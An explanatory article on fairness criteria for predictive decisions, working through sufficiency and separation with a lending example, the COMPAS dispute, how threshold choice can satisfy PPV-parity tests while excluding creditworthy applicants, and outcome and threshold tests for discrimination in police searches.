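# How threshold choice can game sufficiency-based fairness tests, and what separation-based tests catch

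## What do sufficiency and separation ask of a decision?

Sufficiency and separation are two statistical criteria for judging whether a decision rule treats groups of people fairly. They apply to decisions based on predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will reoffend. Sufficiency requires that people who received the same score or decision have the same rate of good outcomes, whatever their group. Separation requires that people with the same outcome had the same chance of being selected, whatever their group. A set of decisions can meet one criterion and fail the other, and a decision-maker can exploit this. For example, a bank can accept only the applicants from one group who are most likely to repay, raising the repayment rate among that group's borrowers until it matches everyone else's. The bank can then pass some tests based on sufficiency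 while refusing many members of the group who would have repaid.

Psychologists studying educational and employment tests worked with similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, notes that Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass considered in 1971 whether the people selected from each group should succeed at the same rate, which is part of sufficiency. The subject reached a wide public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica alleged that a criminal risk score was racially biased.

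### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

An invented lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. It gives each applicant a score S of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1, which estimates the probability that the person would repay a loan. Group A has 300, 200, 200, 200 and 100 applicants at these scores, and group B has 100, 200, 200, 200 and 300. The scores are accurate in both groups, so exactly 140 of the 200 people in each group with a score of 0.7 would repay.

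To turn scores into decisions, the lender needs a threshold, the lowest score at which it grants a loan. This lender uses 0.5 for everybody, a single-threshold rule. It has an innocent reason to do so, since 0.5 keeps the number of mistakes as low as possible, which is what a lender wants if a bad loan and a wrongly refused loan cost it the same. D = 1 means the loan is granted and D = 0 means it is refused, while Y = 1 means the applicant would repay and Y = 0 means they would default. Each applicant falls into one of four cells. The counts for group A are as follows.

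| Group A | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (D = 1) | 510 true positives | 190 false positives | 700 |
| Rejected (D = 0) | 70 false negatives | 230 true negatives | 300 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

The 510 true positives are 270 people with a score of 0.9, 140 with 0.7 and 100 with 0.5. The bottom line of the table gives the group's base rate, the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. It is 0.58 in group A and 0.42 in group B. A real lender would not know the outcomes in the row of rejected applicants, because nobody observes whether a person without a loan would have paid it back.

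Four rates summarise the table, and they differ in whom they count. Two of them divide people by the decision, so they run along the rows:

- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of accepted applicants who repay, P(Y = 1 | D = 1). In group A it is 510/700, or 0.729. Other names for it are precision and hit rate.
- The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid, P(Y = 1 | D = 0). In group A it is 70/300, or 0.233. Many authors report its complement, the negative predictive value (NPV), which is 1 − FOR.

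The other two divide people by the outcome and run down the columns:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender accepts, P(D = 1 | Y = 1). In group A it is 510/580, or 0.879. Its complement is the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender accepts, P(D = 1 | Y = 0). In group A it is 190/420, or 0.452.

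PPV and TPR have the same numerator, the 510 repayers with loans, but different denominators. PPV counts only applicants who received loans, so it leaves out creditworthy applicants whom the lender turned away. Those applicants lower the TPR and raise the FOR.

"Positive" in these terms refers to whatever event the score predicts, whether good or bad. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) point out in *Fairness Metrics* that the positive outcome for a parolee may be a new crime. The positive decision may also be a burden, such as detention, in which case a false positive is a person who bears it without cause.

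### The two criteria

Researchers usually write A for a person's group ("group A" or "group B" in the example) and R for whatever they are testing, which may be a score or a yes/no decision. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

Sufficiency is the condition Y ⊥ A | R. Once R is known, the group carries no further information about the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, group A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, group B), for every value r.

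If R is a yes/no decision, r has only two values, so sufficiency requires only that groups have equal PPV among the accepted and equal FOR among the rejected.

Separation swaps R and Y in the sufficiency condition, requiring R ⊥ A | Y. Once the outcome is known, the group gives no further information about the score or decision. For a yes/no decision, this means equal TPR and equal FPR across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro called this condition equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPR. In their loan example, equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but it places no requirement on how people who would default are treated.

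Separation treats the outcome as a measure of merit. *Classification* describes the outcome as sorting the population into strata of equal claim to acceptance, so that repayers in one group deserve the same treatment as repayers in another, even if one group has more of them. Sufficiency concerns what a prediction means. A decision-maker who sees a score of 0.7, or the label "accepted", should be able to draw the same conclusion from it for everyone. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) associates separation with the perspective of the person being evaluated and sufficiency with that of the decision-maker. A perfect predictor, which accepts all repayers and nobody else, satisfies both criteria, so they can conflict only when the predictor makes mistakes.

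### Scores and decisions can give different answers

Both criteria can be applied to scores or to decisions, and much confusion comes from mixing up these two levels. Score-level sufficiency concerns people with the same score, while decision-level sufficiency concerns everyone who received the same decision, which covers people with many different scores.

The example lender's score satisfies sufficiency. It also has the slightly stronger property of calibration by group, which means that among people of either group with score s, a share s has the positive outcome. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) states that calibration by group implies sufficiency, and that a score satisfying sufficiency can be made calibrated by relabeling its values. Calibration by group often requires no special effort. In *Classification*, a standard model trained on US census data to predict income,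 with no fairness constraint, produced scores close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups.

The lender's decisions are another matter. With the same threshold for both groups, the figures are these:

| Threshold 0.5 for both groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Accepted | 700 | 500 |
| PPV | 0.729 | 0.660 |
| FOR | 0.233 | 0.180 |
| TPR | 0.879 | 0.786 |
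| FPR | 0.452 | 0.293 |

Every row differs across the groups. The decisions fail sufficiency because PPV and FOR differ, and they fail separation because TPR and FPR differ. Yet the lender read every score the same way and applied one rule to everyone.

With a calibrated score, a group's PPV is the average score of its accepted members. Both groups have 200 accepted applicants at 0.7 and 200 at 0.5, but group A has 300 at 0.9 and group B has only 100, so group A's average, and therefore its PPV, is higher. Calibration fixes what each score means, but not how many people in each group receive it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, made the general point that a well-calibrated score can have unequal PPVs at a given threshold because score distributions may differ between groups.

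Hardt and colleagues observed that if a score satisfies separation, so does every decision rule that applies a single threshold to it. The same is not true of sufficiency. Certifying that a score satisfies sufficiency therefore does not certify the decisions based on it, because each group's PPV and FOR depend on the threshold chosen afterward.

Calibration by group and equal error rates can hold together if calibration applies to the score and the error rates apply to the decision. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example with two groups of 50 people and base rates of 80% and 20%. The classifier selects everyone with the positive outcome and wrongly selects a fifth of the others in each group, so TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Each selected person gets a score equal to their group's PPV (40/42 or 10/18), and everyone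 else gets a score of zero, which makes the score calibrated by group. According to the post, such cases are probably very rare in practice.

The term "predictive parity" has two meanings. Chouldechova uses it for equal PPV alone, as do Garg and colleagues, who warn that other authors also require equal NPV. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* uses it for equal PPV and equal FOR together, which for yes/no decisions is the whole of sufficiency. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls the two parts PPV parity and FOR parity, and lists two more names for the full condition, "conditional use accuracy equality" and "overall predictive parity". The distinction matters because a decision-maker can equalise PPV across groups and leave FOR far apart, so "PPV parity" is the safer term for the weaker condition.

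### The COMPAS dispute

The two criteria conflicted in the case of COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that the company Northpointe sold to courts and prisons across the United States. It rates a defendant's risk of committing a new crime on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. Judges in Broward County, Florida, received the scores when they decided whom to release before trial.

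In May 2016 ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in the county in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new offences over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives counts for 7,214 defendants, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. It treats every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. These counts are enough to calculate all four rates, where Y = 1 means reoffending and D = 1 means the higher-risk label.

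| COMPAS, Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended (1 − TPR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled low risk (FOR) | 35.0% | 28.8% |

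ProPublica based its charge on error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than their Black counterparts to be labeled low risk. COMPAS therefore violated separation by a wide margin.

Northpointe responded by comparing predictive values. In both groups, about 60% of defendants labelled higher-risk reoffended, so the label meant much the same for everyone. The company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores have different distributions. According to Chouldechova, another group of critics, Flores and colleagues, defended COMPAS by showing that it was calibrated. Flores and colleagues were testing the score itself, not the decision that Northpointe had tested.

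Northpointe also accused the reporters of confusing two kinds of error, which have different denominators. In the data, 805 Black defendants received the higher-risk label and did not reoffend. They make up 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of the 2,174 who received the label. The corresponding figures for white defendants are 23% and 41%, so the direction of the disparity depends on the denominator. The row label in the *Machine Bias* table, "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", could describe either rate. ProPublica confused the two in its reply to the company, writing that 45% of Black defendants with a higher-risk rating had been misclassified, when its own counts give 37%.

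Northpointe also objected to ProPublica's threshold, arguing that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica replied that the disparity grew when only high scores counted, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to be labeled higher risk (16% against 5%). Chouldechova tested every possible cut-off and found that COMPAS had roughly equal PPV at ProPublica's cut-off and all stricter ones, but unequal error rates across the whole range. She also proved that equal PPV and equal error rates cannot both hold when base rates differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that each party was right about a different quantity.

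That verdict slightly overstates Northpointe's defence. The argument holds for PPV, where the gap is about four percentage points. But among defendants labelled low risk, 35% of the Black group and 29% of the white group reoffended, a somewhat larger gap, so the labels come closer to PPV parity than to full sufficiency. The exact percentages call for some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data. The higher-risk label was also not itself a decision, and one Broward judge told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

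In Broward County, as in the lender example, the group with the higher base rate has the higher PPV, FOR, TPR and FPR. But while group A's high false positive rate means that many people who will default get loans, the high rate for Black defendants meant that many people who would not have reoffended were labeled dangerous, which could keep them in jail. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica consulted, said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

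## How does selecting only the surest members of a group raise its positive predictive value?

At a common threshold of 0.5, the example lender has a PPV of 0.729 in group A and 0.660 in group B. It can close that gap by raising the threshold for group B, without changing any score or finding better applicants. PPV is an average over the people who receive loans, so refusing the weakest of them raises the average.

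### Why the average rises

Canetti, Cohen and colleagues prove in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) that a group's positive predictive value equals the mean score of its accepted members if the score is calibrated and the lender decides by score and group alone, possibly breaking ties at random. A loan officer who also considered something the score missed might pick applicants with scores of 0.5 who repay more than half the time.

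Let f be the density of scores in the group, which describes how many members have scores near each value. At threshold t,

PPV(t) = E[S | S ≥ t] = ( ∫ₜ¹ s f(s) ds ) / P(S ≥ t).

A small rise in t removes the people whose scores lie just above it. The numerator falls at the rate t f(t) and the denominator at the rate f(t), so the quotient rule gives

dPPV/dt = f(t) (PPV(t) − t) / P(S ≥ t).

Everyone with a loan has a score of at least t, so borrowers' average score is also at least t, and the derivative of PPV with respect to t is never negative. PPV rises fastest when many borrowers have scores right at the threshold and the average score of all borrowers is far above it. PPV doesn't change if nobody has a score near t.

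Reliability engineers use the same identity to study component lifetimes. *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate* (Gupta and Bradley, 2008) gives the relation m′(t) = r(t)m(t) − 1, where m(t) is the expected further life of a component that has survived until time t, and r(t) is its failure rate, f(t)/P(S ≥ t) in the notation used here. With scores in place of lifetimes, PPV(t) is t + m(t), and the derivative above follows. For example, the average total lifetime of the light bulbs still burning rises as the short-lived ones fail, although no bulb has improved.

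The lender's scores take only five values, so its PPV moves in steps. If the lender has accepted N people with mean score P and then drops n people with score s, the mean rises by n(P − s)/(N − n). Raising group B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 drops 200 of 500 people, each scoring 0.16 below the average, and PPV rises by 200 × 0.16/300, or 0.107.

| Threshold for group B | Accepted | Repay | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
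| 0.1 (everyone) | 1,000 | 420 | 0.420 |
| 0.3 | 700 | 390 | 0.557 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 330 | 0.660 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 230 | 0.767 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 0.900 |

Each applicant's chance of repaying is the same in the last row as in the first. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increases PPV from 0.660 to 0.900 and reduces the number of repaid loans from 330 to 90.

### Hitting group A's figure exactly

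None of these thresholds gives a PPV of 0.729. Group B's PPV is below group A's at a threshold of 0.5 and above it at 0.7. To match group A, the lender has to split the applicants who share a score. It accepts all 100 people at 0.9, all 200 at 0.7 and a random 50 of the 200 at 0.5. Of these 350 loans, 255 are repaid, the same fraction as group A's 510 out of 700. The lender refuses the other 150 applicants at 0.5, half of whom would have repaid, while it accepts every group A applicant with that score. Group B's TPR drops from 0.786 to 0.607 and its FOR rises from 0.180 to 0.254, but PPV doesn't reflect either change.

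*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* gives a general formula for such rules. Let s be the score at which the lender starts to ration and μ the share of the group it accepts. Then

PPV = s + c/μ,

where c adds up, over all scores above s, the share of the group at that score times its distance above s. For group B, c is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, and 0.5 + 0.08/0.35 = 0.729. Solved for μ, the formula tells a lender how many people to accept for any target it likes, up to the top score of 0.9, which no selection can beat.

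The paper also proves that accepting applicants from the highest score down, with a lottery among those at the cutoff score, yields the highest possible PPV for a given number of acceptances. The lender can therefore accept at most 350 group B applicants while matching group A's PPV of 0.729.

Avoiding losses gives the lender no reason to set a higher threshold for group B. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that when scores are calibrated by group, the same threshold minimises losses in every group. That threshold equals the cost of a wrong acceptance divided by the combined cost of a wrong acceptance and a wrong refusal, which is 0.5 for this lender.

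The lender also has no financial reason to hold back. Suppose a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses one. The 500 loans at threshold 0.5 earn 330 − 170 = 160 units, and the 350 loans under the parity rule also earn 255 − 95 = 160. Applicants who score 0.5 break even on average, so the lender can refuse 150 of them and match group A's PPV without losing profit.

### Parity can raise the bar without any intent to exclude

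A lender that only wants to comply with a PPV rule may also end up setting a stricter threshold for group B, because group B's scores run lower overall. Canetti and colleagues show that equalising PPV requires a stricter threshold for such a group. They call this result "blatantly unfair" because the privileged group gets the more lenient threshold.

The lender could also reach parity by loosening the rule for group A. Canetti and colleagues prove that if all groups share the same set of at least two scores, group-specific thresholds with a lottery at the cut-off can give every group the same PPV, at any value between the highest base rate and the top score. For the example lender, that range is 0.58 to 0.9. The lender could leave group B's rule unchanged and lower group A's PPV to 0.660 by accepting about 133 of the 200 group A applicants who score 0.3. But those loans would lose an average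 of 0.4 units each, so the lender has a financial reason to prefer tightening the rule for group B.

With other costs and score distributions, the most profitable way to equalize positive predictive value (PPV) can be to raise one group's threshold and lower the other's. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, simulated a bank that earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. Without a fairness rule, it would lend to anyone with a repayment probability above 0.30. Two equal-sized groups had base rates of 0.39 and 0.60, and this common threshold gave them PPVs of 0.51 and 0.63. Under PPV parity, the most profitable thresholds were 0.44 for the group with the lower base rate and 0.08 for the other, which gave both a PPV of 0.60. The bank would refuse an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying in the first group but lend to one with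 a 10% chance in the second.

In a further simulation, the group with the higher base rate was only a tenth of the size of the other, and the cheapest option for the bank was to lower that group's PPV. It did so by lending to all group members whose repayment probability was up to 0.84 and refusing those above that, who were the most likely to repay.

If the decision is a burden, raising a group's threshold spares some of its members that burden. Baumann and colleagues also trained a model on ProPublica's COMPAS data and considered a decision-maker who treats releasing someone who reoffends as ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not. The best common threshold for detention was a risk of 0.15. Requiring PPV parity moved it to 0.27 for white defendants and 0.05 for everyone else, so the decision-maker would detain almost all non-white defendants.

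### PPV does not depend on how many people are accepted

The lender can shrink the number of loans to group B by raising the threshold, or it can keep the parity rule and make fewer loans. If it draws 35 of the 350 applicants at random and refuses the rest, the expected PPV is still 0.729, because a random sample has, on average, the same mean score as its pool. About 25 of the 420 creditworthy people in group B would then get a loan. Baumann and colleagues note that a decision-maker can satisfy PPV parity even by selecting a single person from each group, provided the two have the same probability of the positive outcome.

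The lender could also reach the same PPV by accepting different applicants. It could accept the 100 group B applicants at 0.9, skip all 200 at 0.7 and take 75 of those at 0.5. The average score of these 175 people is again 0.729, although the 200 skipped applicants are better risks than the 75 accepted at 0.5.

Lost profit normally discourages a lender from making fewer loans. Baumann and colleagues show that once PPV is fixed, total profit is proportional to the number of people selected. With 35 loans, the example lender would expect to earn 16 units from group B instead of 160. A PPV test does not stop a lender willing to give up that income, or one that never wanted the group's business.

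Very small selections make it harder to hit a target reliably, because the lender's recorded PPV varies by chance. For a random 35 of the 350, its standard deviation is about 7 percentage points, so any result from 59% to 87% would be unremarkable. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, put this sampling error on the order of 1/√n for n test cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. A lender with few loans in group B may therefore miss parity, or appear to reach it, by chance.

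### When a higher bar fails

The derivation depends on people with higher scores being better risks. Suppose that only 60 of the 100 group B applicants who score 0.9 would repay, while the score is right about everyone else. At threshold 0.7, PPV is 200/300, or 0.667, and raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers it to 0.600.

Researchers have studied this problem as selective classification, in which a model makes a prediction only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Its accuracy on the predictions it makes corresponds to the lender's PPV. Doku (2026) states in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that this accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no band of confidence values is predicted more accurately than all the cases above it taken together.

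Doku checked this condition on 10,000 hospital stays that a model had to assign to care pathways. Accuracy rose from 35% with no threshold to 99% at a threshold of 0.95, but at that threshold the model made predictions for fewer than 1% of the stays. The method failed on film ratings, where Doku measured confidence by how many past ratings the model had for a user and a film, and tested it on later ratings. Dropping the least certain 10% of predictions reduced the typical error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than dropping none. Doku attributes this to the count of old ratings, which shows how much data the model has but not whether tastes have since changed.

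The rise in PPV therefore depends on the order of the scores. If the lender's scores for group B were all 0.1 too high, they would no longer be calibrated, but raising the threshold would still raise PPV. Recalibration helps little when the order is wrong, because the usual methods stretch or compress the scores, which Rabanser and Papernot found rarely changes who ranks above whom.

A score can rank people well in the population as a whole and badly within one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested selective classifiers on five sets of images and texts. Average accuracy rose on all five as the confidence threshold went up, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often gained little or nothing:

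- On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task was to predict hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell. The more confident the model was about a member of that group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the worst group improved from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half of all cases. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues trace such failures to misleading shortcuts in the training data. For example, they trained models to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, including people not yet diagnosed. They proved that, for confidence distributions of a common symmetric shape, raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if the model starts out right at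 least half the time in that group, and lowers it otherwise. When they trained models to do as well as possible on the worst-performing group, raising the threshold improved accuracy in every group.

These results apply only partly to lending. Jones and colleagues defined their groups partly by the true answer, such as patients who have the fluid but no tube, whereas a lender's groups contain both repayers and defaulters. The CelebA reversal also could not happen to a yes/no model that is calibrated within a group and predicts the likelier answer, because such a model is right at least half the time in that group. It could still happen if someone has checked the scores' calibration only on the population as a whole.

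Even with a correct ranking, accepting only the highest-scoring members raises PPV little if the scores barely distinguish between people. In the extreme case, everyone in a group has the same score, and the group's PPV equals its base rate however many members the lender accepts. Canetti and colleagues use this case to prove that no rule based on score and group can always equalise PPV between groups with different base rates, unless it accepts nobody from one of them.

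Small groups are most at risk of having such uninformative scores. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that models are less confident about groups with little data, so a confidence threshold makes them abstain most often on the smallest groups. A high threshold can therefore exclude most of a small group even if the lender applies it to everyone. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen existing disparities for this reason. In the arrangement it describes, however, a person still decides the case without seeing the model's prediction, while an applicant who falls below the lender's threshold gets no further review.

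## What can an auditor conclude from equal or unequal success rates?

Auditors use PPV to look for discrimination as well as to certify fairness. Economists call this method the outcome test, and *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) traces it to the economist Gary Becker. Becker argued that an unprejudiced bank's minority and white borrowers would repay at the same rate, even if minority applicants were less creditworthy on the whole. If minority borrowers repay more often, the bank has probably held minority applicants to a higher standard by lending only to exceptionally good ones. The inference is reversed when the decision imposes a burden, such as a police search. If police find contraband less often when they search drivers from one group, they have probably been searching that group on weaker evidence.

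In this literature, "discrimination" means a double standard, with different thresholds for different groups, whatever the motive. A lender that raises group B's threshold only to satisfy a PPV rule discriminates in this sense. Gaebler and Goel (2025) point out in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* that a bank also discriminates if it applies one threshold to scores that understate one group's chance of repaying.

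The benchmark test, an older alternative to the outcome test, compares decision rates. The example lender accepts 70% of group A and 50% of group B at its common threshold. The gap could reflect prejudice or a real difference in creditworthiness. To tell these apart, an auditor would have to compare equally qualified applicants, which requires knowing everything the lender knew about them. The outcome test needs only a list of borrowers and a record of who repaid.

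### The average and the margin

The choice of threshold affects people whose scores are close to it, but PPV is the average success rate of everyone above it, including people whom any plausible threshold would admit. To infer the threshold, an auditor needs the success rate of people who only just cleared it. PPV can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same, a problem known as infra-marginality.

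Success rates can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same threshold, as Simoiu and colleagues illustrate with police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell which drivers have the higher chance. Officers who search everyone with a chance of at least 10% will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. An auditor using the outcome test would conclude that the officers search black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply the same 10% standard to everyone.

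The outcome test gets both of the example lender's rules wrong:

- Under the single-threshold rule, group A has the higher PPV (0.729 against 0.660). The test suggests that the lender held group A to a higher bar, but both groups faced the same one.
- Under the exact-parity rule, which rations loans to group B applicants at 0.5 until the PPVs match, the test finds nothing, although the lender has raised the bar for group B alone.

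Even with the decision rates as well as the success rates, an auditor cannot always tell which group faces discrimination. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. The threshold for searching red drivers is 30% in both situations. In the first, the threshold for blue drivers is 35%, so officers discriminate against red drivers. In the second, it is 25%, so they discriminate against blue drivers. The four rates are still identical because the spread of risk among blue drivers also differs between the situations, and an auditor cannot see that spread.

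### What Einhorn and Bass proposed

The distinction between the average and the margin also affects who should get credit for PPV parity. *Classification* and Lewis (1978), in *A comparison of three models for determining test fairness*, both credit it to Einhorn and Bass. But Cole works through their equations in *Bias in Selection* and describes a rule about the cutoff. An employer chooses the lowest chance of success it will tolerate, say 70%, and sets each group's passing score where an applicant has exactly that chance.

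Cole's account is the more detailed of the two, and other evidence supports it. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) credits equal PPV to Linn, who introduced it in 1973 without advocating it. The paper adds that Linn appears to have misattributed the idea to earlier writers.

With calibrated scores, the rule Cole describes is the single-threshold rule. The example lender follows it when it lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but its PPVs are then unequal. A lender can therefore follow Einhorn and Bass's rule as Cole explains it and still violate the rule Lewis attributes to them.

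Cole notes that the rule can disadvantage groups whose performance the test predicts poorly. Suppose the employer requires a 70% chance of reaching a performance level of 60. An applicant needs a predicted performance of about 65 if predictions for their group typically miss by 10 points, and about 70 if they typically miss by 20. The required probability is the same for both groups, but fewer people in the second group may meet it.

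Cole says that Einhorn and Bass were putting into practice Robert Guion's 1966 definition, under which an employer discriminates unfairly if people with equal chances of success have unequal chances of being hired. The exact-parity rule is unfair under this definition because an applicant with a score of 0.5 is certain to get a loan in group A but has a one-in-four chance in group B.

Even comparing borrowers at the margin would not reveal this, because the lender uses a lottery. The weakest borrowers in both groups have a score of 0.5 and repay half the time. An auditor would have to check how many applicants with that score the lender turned away.

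### When a raised threshold goes unseen

Let PPV_A(t) and PPV_B(t) be the two groups' PPVs at threshold t, and suppose the lender starts with a common threshold t₀. It then raises group B's threshold to some higher value t_B and leaves group A's alone. The outcome test points to discrimination against group B only if

PPV_B(t_B) > PPV_A(t₀).

Raising the threshold on a calibrated score never lowers PPV, so whether the test detects the change depends on the initial PPV gap between groups A and B, Δ = PPV_A(t₀) − PPV_B(t₀).

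If Δ is positive, group B starts with the lower PPV, and the lender can raise group B's threshold until the two PPVs are equal. Before that point, the outcome test wrongly indicates discrimination against group A. For example, if the lender refuses 100 of the 200 group B applicants who score 0.5, it makes 400 loans to the group and 280 are repaid, so group B's PPV is 0.700, still below group A's 0.729. If Δ is zero or negative, any increase that excludes group B applicants with below-average scores pushes group B's PPV further above group A's, and the test immediately indicates discrimination against group B.

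The lender could not have hidden a higher threshold for group A in the same way. Raising group A's threshold to 0.7 would increase its PPV from 0.729 to 0.820 and widen the gap from about 7 percentage points to 16. An auditor using the outcome test would correctly conclude that group A faced a higher threshold, but would have concluded the same when the thresholds were equal.

The size of Δ also determines how many people the lender can exclude. If a group has N accepted members and the lender drops people who all have score s, it can drop

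n = NΔ / (PPV_A(t₀) − s)

of them before the PPVs meet. For group B this is 500 × 0.0686/0.2286, which gives the 150 people whom the exact-parity rule turns away. If nobody in group B had a score above 0.729, no threshold could lift its PPV past group A's, and the lender could refuse almost the entire group without the outcome test ever pointing to it.

Chance variation makes the lender's manipulation even harder to detect. At a threshold of 0.7, group B's PPV is higher than group A's, but with 300 loans in one group and 700 in the other, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, too small for most auditors to rule out chance. The lender could therefore refuse all 200 group B applicants at 0.5 and still have a good chance of avoiding detection.

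When a decision imposes a burden, such as a search, discriminating against a group means applying a lower threshold to it, which lowers its PPV. Discrimination can therefore be hidden if it targets the group that would have the higher PPV under a common threshold. Police could search that group's members on weaker evidence until the success rates matched. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) notes that two racial groups can have the same hit rate even when officers search one of them on less evidence.

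### Estimating the thresholds

Simoiu and colleagues tried to repair the outcome test by estimating the search thresholds. Their threshold test assumes that an officer estimates the probability p that a stopped driver has contraband, searches if p is at least t, and finds contraband with probability p. The threshold t can vary by the driver's race and the police department. The test also assumes that among stopped drivers of one race in one department, p follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes depending on its mean and spread. The search rate is the share of these drivers with p above t, and the hit rate is the average p among those searched.

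Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (mean, spread and threshold) but only two observed rates. With four races and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the unknowns to 606 by assuming that race and department contribute separately to each distribution, so that a racial difference in risk is the same in every department, on a suitable scale. They also use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which pulls estimates for departments with little data towards the average.

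They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test suggests discrimination against black, Hispanic and Asian drivers, because searches of each group were less successful than searches of white drivers. The threshold test also suggests discrimination against black and Hispanic drivers, but it finds little difference between Asian and white drivers. For black drivers, the benchmark and outcome tests gave conflicting results in 42 of the 100 departments. The threshold test found a lower search threshold for black drivers than for white drivers in nearly all of them.

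In Raleigh, the outcome test may have indicated bias against the wrong group. Officers there searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The higher hit rate for black drivers suggests bias against white drivers. But the threshold test estimated that officers searched black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was above 6%, and white drivers only when it was above 9%, which suggests bias against black drivers. Under the test's model, the hit rate for black drivers was higher because some of them had an unusually high risk of carrying contraband that officers could easily recognise.

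Simoiu and colleagues give three reasons to prefer this reading. First, all the tests indicated discrimination for Hispanic drivers in Raleigh, which makes the outcome test's result for black drivers the exception. Second, bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research on traffic stops. Both arguments rest on plausibility, since nobody knows the officers' true thresholds. The third reason has more direct support in the data. Stops of black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search because an officer had seen suspected contraband, and those searches succeeded 52% of the time.

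The main results held up in several checks. When Simoiu and colleagues replaced race with the day of the week, the estimated thresholds barely differed between days, as they should. When they counted only searches based on probable cause and excluded those that might have involved drivers on probation, the estimates rose substantially, to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for black drivers. This was partly because such searches legally require stronger evidence, but black and Hispanic drivers still faced lower thresholds. The data did not record which offence officers suspected. If officers apply a lower threshold for more serious offences and suspect minority drivers of them more often, the test could indicate discrimination where there is none.

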